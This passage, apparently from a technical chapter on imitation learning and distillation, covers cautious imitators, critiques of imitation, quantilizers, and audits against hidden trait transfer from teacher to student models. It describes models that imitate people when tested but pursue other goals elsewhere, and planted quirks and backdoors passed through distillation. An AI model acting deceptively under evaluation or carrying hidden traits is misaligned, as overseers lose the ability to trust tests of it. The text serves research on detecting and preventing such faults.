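Suppose three plausible models of the demonstrator give "left" probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, and "right" probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%. The imitator goes left 50% of the time and right 30%, and asks the demonstrator in the other 20% of cases. If the models all gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

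Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, its probability stays limited when the imitator acts. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. Unlike the guarantees for DAgger, the result doesn't assume that the learner can restart after a failure, so it covers tasks such as driving a van, where a crash can't be undone.

In a small simulation, the imitator took over from a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. A client would leave for good once the recommendations clearly didn't fit. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models. It asked for help about 487 times on average, for roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left in 20 runs.

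The guarantee requires the demonstrator's true policy to be among the candidates, which is the realizability assumption again. Nobody can compare every plausible version of a large neural network, so methods such as ThriftyDAgger compare a handful of trained networks instead. This is practical but loses the guarantee.

### The case against imitation

In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano calls the idea of a "copycat" AI, which predicts what its user would do and does it, "more sensible than it at first appears" but seriously flawed. He doesn't think it is a serious problem that the user knows things the AI doesn't, because the prediction will take that into account. The two-door problem suggests that the missing information can matter a great deal, since even an AI that made the best possible prediction would open a door at random. An imitator that lacks the user's skill has a similar problem,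 because it may start an overtaking manoeuvre that only an expert could finish, when a driver who knew their own limits would stay in lane.

Demonstrators are not always honest or careful. If they deceive someone in one decision out of 1,000, a perfect copy that makes a million decisions a day will deceive someone about 1,000 times a day. Choosing better demonstrations helps with faults that a reviewer can see, but a demonstrator's mistakes are hard to separate from their goals.

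In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger raises a more speculative concern. People plan, so a program that imitates their decisions well will probably contain a planning process. A powerful planner may be simpler to describe than a human one with its quirks, so training that favours simple explanations could produce a planner stronger than the people it imitates.

Recordings of human mistakes count against such a planner. Suppose people make a certain kind of mistake in 5% of decisions, and a stronger planner predicts it in only 1%. The planner's average loss is then higher than an accurate imitator's by

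$$0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.01} + 0.95 \log\frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx 0.041$$

Over 10,000 recorded decisions, this adds up to 413 nats, or about 600 bits. To make up for this, the planner's description would have to be at least 600 bits shorter. With a million decisions, it would have to be 60,000 bits shorter. So with enough data, a learner that weighs simplicity against fit should prefer the human-like explanation.

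This calculation doesn't cover situations unlike the recorded ones. A program could imitate people wherever it has been tested and pursue another goal elsewhere, and its loss on the recordings would be just as low. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that advanced imitation could threaten human survival, including Krueger's and one about deceptive systems of this kind. They conclude that all six are flawed. The arguments concern learners far more capable than those in the experiments above, so the experiments can't be used to determine which side is right.

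For present systems, the comparison between learning from demonstrations and learning from a reward depends mostly on which faults are easier to find. A person can read a sample of demonstrations and judge whether the behaviour is acceptable, but it is much harder to foresee every behaviour that a reward would score highly. Demonstrations lose much of this advantage when the teacher has a hidden trait, because reading them doesn't reveal it.

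A learner can also pursue a reward while straying only a limited distance from the expert. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) ranks the imitator's possible actions by reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how often the imitator would take each one. Any harmful action is then at most $1/q$ times as likely as under plain imitation. If people do something disastrous once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ does it at most once in 10,000, however wrong the reward is. A smaller $q$ gains more reward but weakens this protection.

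### Precautions

Auditing the teacher is the best-supported precaution. Askin and colleagues varied the teacher and the source of the training text separately. When the teacher had learned to give bad medical tutoring, students gave harmful answers about 52% of the time, whether the text came from that teacher or from a different misaligned model. When the other model was the teacher and the text came from the medical one, the rate was 13%.

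An audit can still underestimate what a teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to give teachers a preference. When they moved the statements of that preference from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers were about equally biased but passed on much less of the bias. It can therefore help to distil a small test student and question that too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), students often reported a quirk close to the one planted in their teacher. One teacher gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and its student often reported being positive towards any AI safety researcher.

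Using a teacher from another model family reduces hidden transfer in most experiments with SFT. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found that hidden transfer was substantially weaker across models. The evidence is weaker for on-policy distillation, where Tang and colleagues saw no consistent advantage in changing models. Mixing several teachers should dilute a trait that only one of them has, but this is an inference from the other results, and mixing won't help with traits the teachers share. Using a teacher from another family may also reduce accuracy somewhat, since the best teacher for a skill is sometimes from the student's own family.

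Whichever teacher a student had, it should be tested for more than the teacher's known traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with a favourite colour, animal or city, and found that some other answer gained more than the teacher's own favourite in 75% of cases. For example, a teacher whose favourite was emerald could make its student favour green. Askin and colleagues found that harmful behaviour carried over more to the same kind of task on other subjects than to other tasks on the same subject. If a teacher gives bad medical advice, its student should therefore be tested on financial advice before medical summaries.

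Fine-tuning changes some behaviour whatever the data, so it is useful to compare the student with a control student trained in the same way by a teacher without the trait. Where possible, the engineer should check the probabilities the student assigns to worrying answers as well as sampling its answers, and repeat the test with the system prompts used in training and in operation.

Defences during training are less mature. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that finds and blocks a hidden trait that has not been identified in advance. The method was tested on a single model, and it assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, which would not be true of a backdoor that is active only when triggered.

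If the tests find a harmful trait, further distillation may remove it. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models to misbehave, then trained them on ordinary prompts with a well-behaved teacher. SFT and both kinds of distillation brought the rate of harmful answers back close to its original level. The models had gone through extensive safety training before the experiment, which may have made them easier to repair than models that never had it.
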